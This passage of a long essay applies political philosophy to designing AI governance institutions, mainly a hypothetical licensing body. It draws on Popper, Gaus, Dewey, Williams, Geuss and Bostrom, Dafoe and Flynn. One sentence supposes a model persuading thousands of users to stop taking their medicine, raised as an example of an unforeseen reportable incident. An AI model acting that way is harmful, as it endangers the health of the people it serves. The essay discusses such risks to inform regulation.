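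The philosopher Karl Popper built an argument on this kind of ignorance in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His targets were theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the future from laws of historical development. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
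2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that serves as a basis for prediction, and historicism fails.

Popper's argument depends almost entirely on its second step, that we cannot predict future knowledge. An article in Mises Wire explains his reasoning: anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. For instance, a person in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would have made the discovery then.

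The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

The argument is a good one, but it only rules out predicting what a discovery will consist of. People can still predict that somebody will solve a certain problem, or what will happen if they do. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have known, without any idea of a wheel, that if anyone found an easier way to move heavy loads, people would trade over longer distances. Popper accepted this in his preface, where he wrote that the argument allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and excludes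 only predictions of history to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

A legislator in 2027 could reasonably predict that if a model can design dangerous viruses, some people will try to misuse it. But she couldn't be sure that computing power would still be the right thing to measure, because she couldn't foresee what new training methods people might invent.

Popper still thought people should design institutions. *Popper's Proposal for Piecemeal Social Engineering* opens with his statement that instead of posing as prophets "we must become the makers of our fate". He distinguished two kinds of social engineering. Utopian engineers try to remodel a whole society according to a blueprint. Piecemeal engineers make limited changes, compare the results with what they expected, and watch for unwanted consequences, which he thought every reform has. They avoid reforms so large and complicated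 that nobody could tell which change had caused which effect.

By this test, a licensing body is probably a piecemeal reform if it has a limited task and people check its results, even if it is designed before the technology arrives. Introducing it together with new liability rules, a new tax on computing and a ban on open release would be closer to utopian engineering, because the legislature couldn't separate the effects of the four measures.

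Learning from even one reform can be difficult. Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack* objects that Popper's evidence for small-scale learning is everyday experience, such as knowing when to queue for cinema tickets, and that he himself called this experience pre-scientific. A cinemagoer also finds out the same evening whether she was right. If a country introduces licences and no disaster follows, it can't tell from that alone whether the licences prevented one.

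Piecemeal reform also works only if some series of small improvements leads to a good result. Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, argued that often none does.

### Rugged landscapes

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus pictured possible societies as points in a landscape. A point's height represents how just the society is, and the horizontal distance between two points represents how much their institutions differ. If the landscape has only one peak, people who always move uphill will reach it without knowing where it is, so Sen's comparisons of nearby options are all they need. If it has many peaks, they may end up on a low one.

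Landscapes become rugged when features interact. Gaus took his model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who studied how genes jointly affect an organism's fitness. The model has *N* features, and the contribution of each depends on *K* others. When *K* is 0, changing one feature usually changes the total only a little, so neighbouring points have similar heights. When *K* is *N* − 1, each feature's contribution depends on all the others, and you can't predict a point's height from the heights of its neighbours.

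The number of possible designs also grows quickly with the number of policy areas. The social scientist Scott Page imagined a society that could organise each of ten policy areas by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Replying to his critics, Gaus worked with four areas: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. In his example, a society where a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets handle the rest scores 50 for justice. A democratic socialist's ideal, which leaves private goods to the market and puts everything else to a vote, scores 100.

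Voting on public goods would bring this society closer to the ideal, but might lower its score to 40 if rich people could sway the vote. Putting officials in charge of incomes might raise the score to 60, but would take the society further from the ideal. Reformers must often choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a distant ideal that they understand much less well, a dilemma Gaus called The Choice. Neufeld and Watson's *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?* quotes the premise behind it, that people have "far better information about the realization of justice in our own neighbourhood" than about remote possibilities.

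A smaller example makes it possible to check every design. Suppose a body reviews AI models before release, relies on the companies' own tests and can only give advice. Reformers could have it review models before training, employ its own testers or issue binding decisions. They could make or skip each change, so there are 2³ = 8 designs. The scores for these designs are invented.

| Features changed | Number of designs | Score today | Score after a new technology |
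|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Single changes might do harm. Earlier review could cause delay without giving an advisory body any more influence. New testers cost money, and companies could ignore their findings. If binding decisions were based on the companies' own tests, the companies would have a reason to hide bad results.

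Reformers who accept only improvements never leave the present design, which scores 5, because all three of its neighbours score 4. Reformers who change one feature at a time can reach the design that scores 10 only by passing through one that scores 4 and then one that scores 3. If each change takes a year, the scores over the three years total 17, compared with 15 for keeping the present design.

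Changing all three features is worthwhile only if the 10 is correct, however, and that is the least certain number in the table. Reformers have run the present design and may have seen something like its neighbours, but nobody has run a body with all three features changed. Suppose a legislature changed all three at once, and the result scored 10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The expected score would be 10*p*, which is higher than the present 5 only if *p* is above one half. Making the changes in a single statute would avoid the bad years in between, but it wouldn't make the estimate more reliable.

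Now suppose the present design can't handle a new technology, so the design's score falls to 1 while the others stay the same. Any single change is now an improvement, and cautious reformers move to a design that scores 4. They stop there, short of the best design, because another single change would take them back to 1 or down to 3.

It has also changed the case for the big leap, though by less than one might think. The leap is better than keeping the failing design, which scores 1, whenever *p* is above 0.1. But reformers could get a 4 by changing one feature, so the leap is the better option only if *p* is above 0.4. People who argue that we need a completely new system because existing institutions can't handle AI often compare the leap with the failing design, when they should compare it with the one-feature change.

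All this assumes that the technology doesn't change the other seven scores, which is doubtful. A technology that ruins the present design would probably affect similar designs too, and people's experience of those designs dates from before it arrived. That weakens Gaus's reason for staying close to the present design, but it doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of distant designs.

Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, objects that Gaus's model takes the scores for granted, when theories of ideal justice are supposed to provide the reasoning that would justify them. He also points out that the model needs numerical scores and not just a ranking, which is a strong assumption about what people can measure. In the eight-design example, a ranking is enough to show that cautious reformers get stuck, but the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 depend on the scores. Gaus answered that different models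 suit different purposes, and that a model that only ranks societies can't represent how far apart they are, so it would miss The Choice altogether.

Neufeld and Watson complain that Gaus gives few concrete cases, and that most of them are twentieth-century communist movements. They doubt that moving towards something like Rawls's property-owning democracy would mean giving up any large improvement nearby. Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, goes further, claiming that no existing contemporary theory of justice works the way the model assumes.

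Stone's objection matters more to philosophers than to someone designing a regulator. Whether or not Rawls's theory fits the model, the features of real institutions interact. The polluting monopoly was a rugged landscape with two features, because either reform alone lowered the surplus and only the two together restored it. Gaus also cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing one rule of an institution can lead to very different outcomes.

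But Neufeld and Watson are right to ask for cases, because some features hardly interact. A deadline for decisions and a ban on officials taking jobs in the industry would probably each help whatever the rest of the design, so designers can settle such features early. They have more reason to be careful with features whose value depends on one another, like the timing of a review and the power to enforce it.

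### Discovering the state by experiment

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought people should expect to discover their institutions through experiment. *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) starts from the fact that what people do together often affects others who had no part in it. When these indirect consequences are serious enough to need systematic control, the people they affect form what he called a public. A state is a public that has organised itself, with officials to look after its interests.

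New technologies change who affects whom, so they create new publics. A railway affects farmers whose prices now depend on its freight charges, even if they never board a train. Dewey thought the members of such a public usually take a long time to recognise that they form one, because they feel the consequences before they can trace the causes. The new public also inherits agencies that an older public built for other purposes, and these can obstruct it.

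Dewey denied that philosophers could work out the best form of the state, because conditions keep changing and so "the State must always be rediscovered". He wanted people to treat policies as working hypotheses and to watch closely what happened when they acted on them. Experts alone couldn't do this because, he wrote, the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker may know best how to fix it. Philosophy and social science could still help by improving the methods of experiment, so that people learn more from their mistakes.

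This picture works much better for harms that people notice, survive and can put right than for harms that nobody can undo. If a licensing body takes too long over harmless models, applicants will complain and a legislature can shorten the process. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, whatever the public later learns about the model.

Designers also learn little about rare disasters from experience. Suppose each release of a powerful model carried a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of fifty releases without a catastrophe would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. A country with that record might take it as evidence that its rules worked, even though the record would be more likely than not at a level of risk that few people would accept. At that level, the chance of a catastrophe within the next sixty-nine releases would be about one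 half.

Dewey listed how irreparable consequences are, how far they reach and how regularly they recur among the signs that a matter calls for public control. This makes the problem harder, because on his account the public has the most reason to act where learning by trial and error is most dangerous.

Some of the experiments can be safe, however. The licensing body could have testers try to smuggle a disguised dangerous model past its examiners, or rehearse an emergency suspension on a harmless one. It could let companies offer a model through an API, where they can withdraw it, before allowing them to publish the weights. This would preserve the corrigibility that Collingridge wanted. These experiments vary the institution while limiting the harm, so people can learn from its failures.

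Experiments require someone to have the authority to delay the irreversible step while they go on. A legislature has to grant that authority before it has the evidence, so it must rely on a general expectation about what the technology could do.

### Consequences that people can foresee

Popper thought people already have some general knowledge of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he suggested stating social laws as claims about what nobody can achieve. One of his examples was that you can't give people power over others without tempting them to misuse it. Another was that consumers in an industrial society can't organise pressure groups as effectively as some producers can.

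Both statements help with the design of a licensing body, although they don't mention a particular invention. They suggest that its officials need oversight, and that the companies it licenses will lobby it harder than the public does. Such generalisations can be wrong. Popper also listed the claim that a country can't have full employment without inflation, which economists still dispute.

Designers can make some forecasts from a technology's costs. If the first copy of a product is very expensive to make and further copies cost almost nothing, a few large suppliers will probably dominate the market, because they can spread the initial cost over many customers and charge prices that a small newcomer can't match. A designer can expect this of AI models that are expensive to train, without knowing what the models will be able to do. She can also expect more people to attempt a harmful act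 if a technology makes it much easier, but she won't know how many more, and she would need that number to set a threshold.

In *The World Set Free* (1914), the novelist H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" that destroy cities, and survivors who establish a world government to prevent another war. He correctly predicted that releasing the energy in atoms would produce terribly powerful weapons and that people would then propose international control, but he was wrong about nearly everything an inspector would need to know. His bombs were made of an imaginary element, went on exploding for weeks, and were small enough for an airman to drop by hand. A statesman who took the novel seriously in 1914 could have argued for international control of atomic weapons, but he couldn't have known that this would require tracking uranium, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938.

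## Realist objections from power and legitimacy

Knowing the physics of uranium would not have enabled a statesman in 1914 to establish international control of nuclear technology. He would still have had to persuade rival governments to let foreign inspectors into their mines, in the year those governments went to war. By 1946 governments knew the physics, but the American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, still failed.

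Political realists, who start from power, conflict and legitimacy instead of moral principles, think difficulties of this kind are the main ones. An institution is legitimate if its right to rule can be justified to the people it rules. *Playing Kant at the Court of King Arthur*, an essay in this tradition, points out that people who agreed on moral principles might still break them or interpret the evidence differently. Much of the problem of governing a technology would therefore remain even if we understood the technology completely.

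### Williams on order and legitimacy

In "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", an essay in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) objected to a view of where rules come from that he called "political moralism". On this view, a theorist works out what morality requires, and politics either carries it out, as utilitarians want governments to increase happiness, or stays within its limits, as in Rawls's theory. Williams did not oppose recommending rules, having sat on public inquiries into gambling, film censorship and drug law.

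Williams began instead with what he called the first political question, how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". It comes first because people can't answer, or even raise, any other political question until they have dealt with it. They never settle it permanently, and what counts as an answer changes with historical circumstances. Williams took the question from Thomas Hobbes, who thought it so demanding that answering it would determine most other political arrangements. Williams thought several arrangements might keep order, but only some would be legitimate.

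A state that keeps order by terrorising some of its people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. Williams therefore proposed a "basic legitimation demand" that the state offer a justification of its power to each person over whom it claims authority. He illustrated the demand's limits with the helots, whom the Spartans held in servitude. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the helots when they took office. This was open warfare, and the Spartans didn't claim that the helots had a duty to obey. But a state that coerces people and also tells them they would be wrong to fight back is claiming authority, so it owes them a justification other than its own strength.

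A body that licenses AI would fine companies and close data centres, and it would claim that the companies had no right to resist. It would also have to answer to the wider public, because Williams counted a state's failure to protect a badly exposed group as an objection to that state.

A justification has to "make sense", in Williams's phrase, to the people who live under the power it justifies. Everyone understands why people seize power, but a tyrant's behaviour still doesn't make sense as an example of authority. Which justifications make sense depends on the period. Many Europeans once accepted that God had appointed their king, but few would now. Williams's slogan was that legitimacy plus modernity equals liberalism, where "liberalism" covers a range of arrangements. He thought it silly to conclude that every non-liberal state in the past had been illegitimate.

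Williams added what he called the critical theory principle to prevent rulers from manufacturing consent. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if they accept it only because the power being justified has made them do so. He admitted that it is hard to tell when power has produced a belief.

### Justifying an institution to people who come later

Suppose a legislator designs the licensing body in 2027 and it is still operating in 2037. She can give today's citizens reasons to accept it, but the citizens of 2037 will need reasons that make sense in circumstances she can't yet see. She might say that licences make AI much safer and slow it down only a little. By 2037, some people may be waiting for a medical model that has been under review for two years. Others may have lost their wages to AI and live on payments funded by taxes on the licensed companies,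 so a regulator that can close those companies would threaten their income.

Better forecasting would help her anticipate these complaints, but it couldn't make the licensing body legitimate to people who haven't yet considered it. Williams wrote that "no political theory, liberal or other, can determine by itself its own application". Whether a theory makes sense to people depends on what many others have done in the meantime, very little of which the theorist controls. But he allowed that political argument can help create the conditions it foresees, as liberal argument has. For example, if the body publishes its reasons from its first day, people may come to expect reasons and to distrust a regulator that gives none.

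The rule about manufactured consent creates a special difficulty for AI. If people in 2037 get most of their political information from models made by the companies the body licenses, a survey showing that they are content with the arrangement would prove little. A designer can take some precautions early, such as giving outside critics access to the body's records and forbidding licence holders to train their models to praise the regulator.

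Institutions can outlive the people who first accepted them. Nobody alive today voted to ratify the US Constitution, yet each generation has found reasons to keep it and has sometimes amended it. So Williams's argument doesn't rule out designing an institution early. It supports giving later generations ways to demand reasons and change the rules, and it counts against provisions they can't amend.

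It also counts against the hope that excellent staff will make an institution legitimate. According to Geoffrey Hawthorn's introduction to the book, Williams once asked an audience to imagine the ideal organisation for stopping atrocities abroad, run by respected and independent people, funded by limitlessly generous billionaires, and with forces that could face down any state. The one remaining difficulty was whom it would answer to. If it answered to governments, ordinary politics would return, and if it answered to "the moral consciousness of humankind", nobody would have the power to dismiss anyone. An international AI agency with the best scientists in the world would face the same question.

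### Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit

Raymond Geuss, a philosopher at Cambridge, was more hostile to moral theory. In *Philosophy and Real Politics*, Geuss (2008) attacked what he called the "ethics-first" view, that one can first complete an ideal theory of how people should act and then apply it to the facts of a political situation. He agreed that people in politics act on ideas of what is good, but he thought those ideas are usually half-formed and inconsistent, and that they change when people act on them. New technologies change them too, and can let people treat each other in ways that no rule covers, as organ transplants did.

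Geuss wanted theorists to start from Lenin's question, "Who whom?", which he expanded to "who does what to whom for whose benefit?" His example is a sign in the Underground saying that non-payment of fares will be punished, which in practice means that a police officer may arrest and fine a particular passenger. He added that theorists should ask who *could* do what to whom, since people with enough power often get their way without using it.

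Under the rule "no training above the threshold without a licence", when an official refuses a company's application, its investors lose money and a rival that already has a licence gains. Officials might also approve a large company's applications because they know it could move its data centres abroad, even if it never threatens to.

Geuss complained that Rawls never explicitly discusses power. *Rawls and Political Realism* replies that Rawls did describe how to carry out his theory, through a property-owning democracy, though Rawls left the choice of system open. Geuss also argued that equal rules can favour the strong, as when equal terms of trade impoverish the weaker of two economies. For example, a licence fee of ten million dollars would be the same for all applicants, but it would keep most universities out while barely affecting a company with billions in revenue.

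Geuss argues that proposing a theory is also a political act. When Truman told Stalin about the atomic bomb in 1945, he was both informing him and trying to intimidate him. Similarly, when Anthropic circulates a draft bill that would govern its own conduct, a reader can judge the arguments on their merits and still ask what the company would gain.

One part of Geuss's account favours preparing designs early. He stressed that political opportunities may never recur, and that each action changes the situation for later ones. If a serious accident makes a legislature willing to act for a few months, people who already have a workable draft will have an advantage over those still deciding what they want. Geuss thought they could not use a theory to decide when to act, because politics is more like a craft than like applying a theory.

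A review of Geuss's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that people who put ethics first can still be realistic about motives. They can hold that justice requires public health care, expect the rich not to support it for that reason, and offer it to everyone so that the rich would also lose if it were cut. The review also questions whether Geuss avoids universal principles. He judges whether a set of rights "makes sense" in a particular society, but explaining why it does seems to require a principle that holds everywhere, as in Cohen's argument about facts. This is a good reply to the claim that no such principles exist. Geuss's questions about power still need answers, because an institution with sound principles can fail if the people it governs are powerful enough to ignore it.

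### Technology and the bargain behind institutions

If institutions rest on a balance of power, a technology that shifts the balance could undermine them even if their rules stay the same. Dean Ball made this argument in 2026 in the opening essay of a blog by his Strategic Futures team at OpenAI. He started from James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers", limits on power that exist only on paper, could restrain people who want more power. Madison and the other American founders tried to set one centre of power against another.

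Ball's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers.
2. Because these people could withhold it, rulers had to bargain with them, and the modern state grew out of that bargaining.
3. Autonomous machines may soon do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and governments may be able to live on revenue from data centres.
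4. Rulers might then no longer need the bargain, and ordinary people could lose their influence even if they went on voting.

An illegal order is harder to keep secret when more people are needed to carry it out. Suppose it takes 200 people, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. If machines reduce the number of people to ten, the chance of secrecy rises to about 82 percent, even though each person is as likely as before to expose the order. It rises further if the ruler can choose the ten for their loyalty.

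The first step of Ball's argument is broadly right, but cooperation has never guaranteed good government, since many tyrants have had soldiers willing to serve them. Oil is a loose comparison for the later steps. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are autocratic. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, if they are strong enough beforehand, though Norway's government still needed human soldiers and officials.

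Ball offers six principles for a response:

- People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even at some cost to security and growth.
- They should be responsible for misusing it.
- Collective action should cover only a small class of serious risks, and be as narrow and modest as possible.
- Law should favour individuals and small organisations where it can.
- Human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs.
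- When an AI system does something with high stakes for bystanders, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation, with protection for privacy.

Within the five levels of specification, these principles are aims and criteria, and for now they too exist only on paper. They don't specify who would do the tracing or which risks count as serious. Ball acknowledges that the principles conflict and that his team still has to work out how to balance them.

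Geuss's question about who benefits also applies here. Ball says his views are not OpenAI's, but a principle that keeps collective action narrow would benefit a company that governments might otherwise regulate broadly. He also writes that no company or small group of companies should control the economy, a principle that would constrain OpenAI if it became dominant. His employer's stake doesn't refute his argument about labour, but it is a reason to examine the list closely.

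Ball worries mostly about too much power at the top, but also rejects a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, treat these two dangers as opposite sides of a "narrow corridor", an idea borrowed from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Free societies survive in this corridor because state and society are each strong enough to check the other. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that society can't control, and on the other is an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could push a country toward either one, by giving the state much better surveillance or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its authority.

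The paper traces these effects at three levels. AI could replace the judgment of individual officials, including, presumably, their willingness to refuse a bad order; agencies could reorganise around large computer systems; and how citizens tell governments what they want could change. The paper recommends privacy-protecting technology, human oversight of automated agencies, new forms of citizen participation and regulation that adapts. These measures have conflicting effects, since oversight that restrains a despotic state might also slow a weak one. A designer would therefore need to know which side of the corridor her country was drifting towards.

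The shift could also be slower than improvements in AI suggest, because a state doesn't gain power from AI until its officials are organised to use it. Bullock and colleagues describe a government system that flagged firms as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

The argument about bargaining power gives people a reason to secure laws early, while they can still strike, refuse orders and withhold taxes. But once they can no longer do those things, they may have no way to enforce the laws they won. Madison's remedy would be to divide control over the machines. A constitution could require, for instance, that police robots obey an order only if officials from two separate branches authorise it, and that engineers answerable to neither branch maintain the authorisation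 system. This would be harder to override than a written ban, but it only works while the people who control the system have different interests.

### Standards that people will not meet

Geuss called theories like Rawls's "nonstarters" in real politics, partly because they don't explain how anyone would implement their demands. In *Utopophobia* (2020), the American philosopher David Estlund defended theories that ask more of people than they will ever give. He argued that a standard isn't false just because people will not meet it.

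Suppose a principle requires AI companies to hold back a profitable model until they have shown that it is safe, and everyone expects them to release it anyway. That expectation doesn't refute the principle, because the companies' executives could order a delay and just don't want to. Similarly, a person's selfishness doesn't refute a rule against selfishness. The principle might be mistaken if the companies were unable to wait, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

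Estlund agreed that people need other guidance once they know that others won't comply. So his argument defends an institution's aims against the charge of being unrealistic, but leaves its design to non-ideal theory. Geuss could accept most of this, since he insisted that even an eternally valid principle might have no effect on what people do.

Williams objects instead that a correct principle doesn't by itself entitle anyone to enforce it. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) makes a similar point against rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if the licensing body's scientists were right about every model they examined, they would still owe the public a justification for their authority.

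### Whether Williams avoids moral premises

Sleat (2010), in *Bernard Williams and the possibility of a realist political theory*, sympathises with realism but argues that Williams kept much of the liberalism he criticised. Williams said that a state owes a justification to everyone it claims to rule. Sleat asks why it owes one to everyone, when many societies have offered reasons only to people of the right religion, class or tribe. He thinks Williams can include the rest only by assuming that all people matter morally, a premise that comes from outside politics. Sleat would let historical circumstances decide who is owed a justification.

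Sleat also thinks Williams relies on a consensus that doesn't exist. People have to agree about what modern conditions are before they can conclude that only liberal states make sense in them. Marxists conclude from the modern economy that only socialism could be legitimate, and many anarchists conclude that no modern state is legitimate. Where people do agree, Sleat argues, political power has helped to produce the agreement, for example through liberal education, so it might not count by Williams's own rule.

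Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, and Voinea (2015), in *A Realist Critique of Moralism in Politics*, reply that critics have misread Williams. His text partly supports them. On his account, a state owes someone a reason because it claims that person would be wrong to resist, regardless of how much it values that person. But a state can avoid this demand by making no such claim, as Sparta did with the helots, and Williams conceded that explaining what was wrong with their slavery would require a further account. Sleat therefore seems right about people over whom the state claims no authority, but not about its subjects.

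Those outsiders matter a great deal if a technology can cause harm across borders. An American licensing body that approved a dangerous model would expose people in Kenya to it. The body would not be claiming authority over them, so Williams's demand gives them no right to a justification. They would still be protected, as much as anyone else, by the moral principle that people should not expose others to grave danger without safeguards. A realist could still ask how they would get the American body to listen.

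### Agreement on practice without agreement on theory

If Sleat is right that consensus on political fundamentals is unlikely, an institution that depends on it will probably never start. In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a way around this problem, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a rule or a decision without settling why it is right. Judges often agree on who should win a case while holding different theories of law. The philosopher Jacques Maritain said that the thinkers who drew up lists of universal human rights in the 1940s agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

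In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to two groups of AI policy researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with later, possibly catastrophic ones. They recommend setting theory aside when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They warn that a public quarrel in 2003 may have deprived nanotechnology researchers of a chance to influence policy. Their model for cooperation is the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to a few concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

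Designers therefore don't have to settle on aims in advance and derive rules from them, because people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about its aim. For example, one supporter of a requirement that developers report serious incidents may want to find discrimination, another may want early signs that people are losing control of AI systems, and a company may prefer one national rule to fifty different state laws.

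The weakness shows when something happens that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. Suppose a model persuades thousands of users to stop taking their medicine. The supporters never agreed on what reporting was for, so they have no common basis for deciding whether this is an incident. Such cases will be frequent with a new technology, so the agreement needs a procedure for deciding them that the losers can still accept. Stix and Maas also have in mind an agreement among researchers who want more influence over policymakers, and the public that would live under the resulting rules is not a party to it.

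Such an agreement also depends on each party still having its own reasons to keep it. The missile treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build the defences the treaty prohibited.

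## Governance proposals written for advanced AI

### Ideal governance as a research field

In a 2018 research agenda, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, asked what institutions people would build for AI if they could cooperate as fully as they liked. He wanted researchers to study what AI can do, how governments and companies compete over it, and "ideal governance", meaning the institutions and norms that people should want for advanced AI.

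In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked in a blog post how people should govern an institution they could set up from scratch. One option he discussed was sortition, or choosing decision-makers by lot, as courts choose juries. It appeals partly because it stops people from gaining office by scheming. Ideal governance in this sense can therefore include safeguards against misbehavior, which Rawls would have counted as non-ideal theory.

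Critics have called this kind of work dangerous, demotivating and useless. The first charge goes back to Popper, who thought utopian plans lead to violence. People who are certain of their goal may excuse almost anything done to reach it. Robert Nozick argued that a single plan can't suit everyone. He listed many people, including Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Emma Goldman, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Defenders of ideal governance reply that a plan for institutions need not tell people how to live, and that people can revise a long-term goal. These replies seem right about a body that licenses AI models, which would have no say over anyone's marriage or religion. They are weaker for a plan that would be hard to revise, such as a world government with a monopoly on powerful AI.

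Some worry that a distant ideal makes present efforts look hopeless and motivates people less than warnings of catastrophe do. That may be true of some people and not of others, but it has little bearing on whether a design is good.

The charge that such goals are useless is more serious. If nobody knows how AI will develop, a goal chosen today may not apply later. Defenders answer that even a vague goal can change what people do now. For example, someone who wants machines to take over only the dull jobs has a reason to fund AI systems that work alongside people, while someone who wants machines to do all the work has more reason to prepare a basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they have a job. This is a fair reply, but it only supports choosing an aim and a broad direction.

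Any detailed account of a world transformed by AI will look strange. An eleventh-century abbot who thought lending at interest was a sin would not have believed that a country with a central bank and no king could prosper. So readers can't dismiss a proposal just because it looks odd. This deprives them of a useful check, because people often spot a bad plan by noticing that it conflicts with how they know institutions work.

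### The vector field method

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to work out what people should want from the governance of advanced AI without first deciding whose political values are right. They consider superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities and could do almost all human work, including scientific research. They assume it may arrive this century but don't argue that it will.

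A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, like the wind arrows on a weather map. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows how someone who holds that position should change her view if superintelligence is coming.

Let *X* be the weight a person thinks states should now give to some goal, such as economic equality. Let f_Y(*X*) be the weight the same person should give that goal in *Y*, the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed amount *a*, so f_Y(*X*) = *X* + *a*. If *a* is 1, a socialist who puts equality at 8 on a ten-point scale should move to 9, and a libertarian who puts it at 2 should move to 3.

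The socialist and the libertarian have moved in the same direction, but they may still disagree about every policy. If present policy is at 5, the socialist still wants to raise it and the libertarian still wants to lower it. They can infer from the arrow only that a fair compromise should now be closer to 6.

Bostrom and colleagues allow for more complicated functions. People might need to think about equality differently, for example, because some kinds of inequality would stop mattering and others would matter more. But if every ideology had its own unrelated answer, f would be no more than a lookup table, and the method would be pointless. They argue that there are patterns, and they express them as twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, under four headings:

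- **Efficiency.** Superintelligence could make people enormously richer or kill them all. This is a reason to want progress that is both safe and reasonably fast, little chaos along the way, and the ability to take drastic measures if global cooperation is about to fail catastrophically.
- **Allocation.** Everyone would bear the risk, and wealth and power could change hands very quickly. This is a reason to want benefits for everyone, at least a little generosity towards many different values, and continuity.
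- **Population.** People might create digital minds in huge numbers. This is a reason to want protection for any that can suffer, and coordinated decisions about how many to create.
- **Process.** Events would move fast, and familiar norms might stop making sense. This is a reason to want decision-makers who understand the technology and can act quickly, and rules that can change.

### From shared risk to shared benefit

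The argument for the desideratum of universal benefit illustrates the method. Bostrom and colleagues start from the claim that building superintelligence would carry some risk of catastrophe for everyone alive. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still be exposed to this risk. They argue that it is unfair to impose a risk on someone without giving her a corresponding share of the benefits if things go well, so anyone who cares about fairness should want AI development to compensate everybody it endangers. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which matters most when nobody could compensate the victim after the harm, for instance because the victim would be dead.

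The argument is good, but it doesn't determine how much the girl should get. If superintelligence carried a 1 percent risk of killing her, and the appropriate compensation for certain death were $1 million, she would be owed $10,000. Eight billion people would be owed $80 trillion, about as much as the world produced in 2017. With a risk of 0.1 percent and a sum of $100,000, she would be owed $100 and the total would be $800 billion. The argument also doesn't determine who should pay, or whether the money should go to her, her parents or the government of Azerbaijan.

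A licensing body could require payments into a compensation fund as a condition of every licence. This would be what Cohen calls a rule of regulation. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if developers have to pay for the risks they impose but can't collect payment for the benefits they give to others, they may do less useful work than if there were no payments for either.

The desideratum about generosity depends even more on facts. As a society gets richer, satisfying values that few people hold strongly takes a smaller share of its income. Suppose a government has income *G* and values its own spending logarithmically, so that spending *G* is worth ln *G* and each doubling adds the same value. A cause such as ending factory farming would cost *C* to achieve fully, and the government values achieving it at *v*. It will pay if *v* is greater than ln *G* − ln(*G* − *C*). If *C* is a tenth of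 its income, *v* must exceed about 0.105. If its income then grows a hundredfold and *C* stays the same, *v* must exceed only about 0.001, so even a government that cares very little about the cause would pay for it.

But if *v* is zero, the government never pays, however rich it gets. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that in a very rich world, the average generosity of powerful people would matter less than whether any of them had no generosity at all. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

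They also estimate that world output would have to grow 50 to 75 times, or about six doublings, before 5 percent of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that with cheap human-level machines the economy might double every year or even every month, which would shorten the wait to between six months and six years. How soon a government should plan for this depends much more on which forecast is right than on ethical views.

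### Whether the method is neutral

Bostrom and colleagues claim to be only "somewhat neutral" between the views and interests common among influential actors. Geuss would probably have asked about the views and interests of people without influence.

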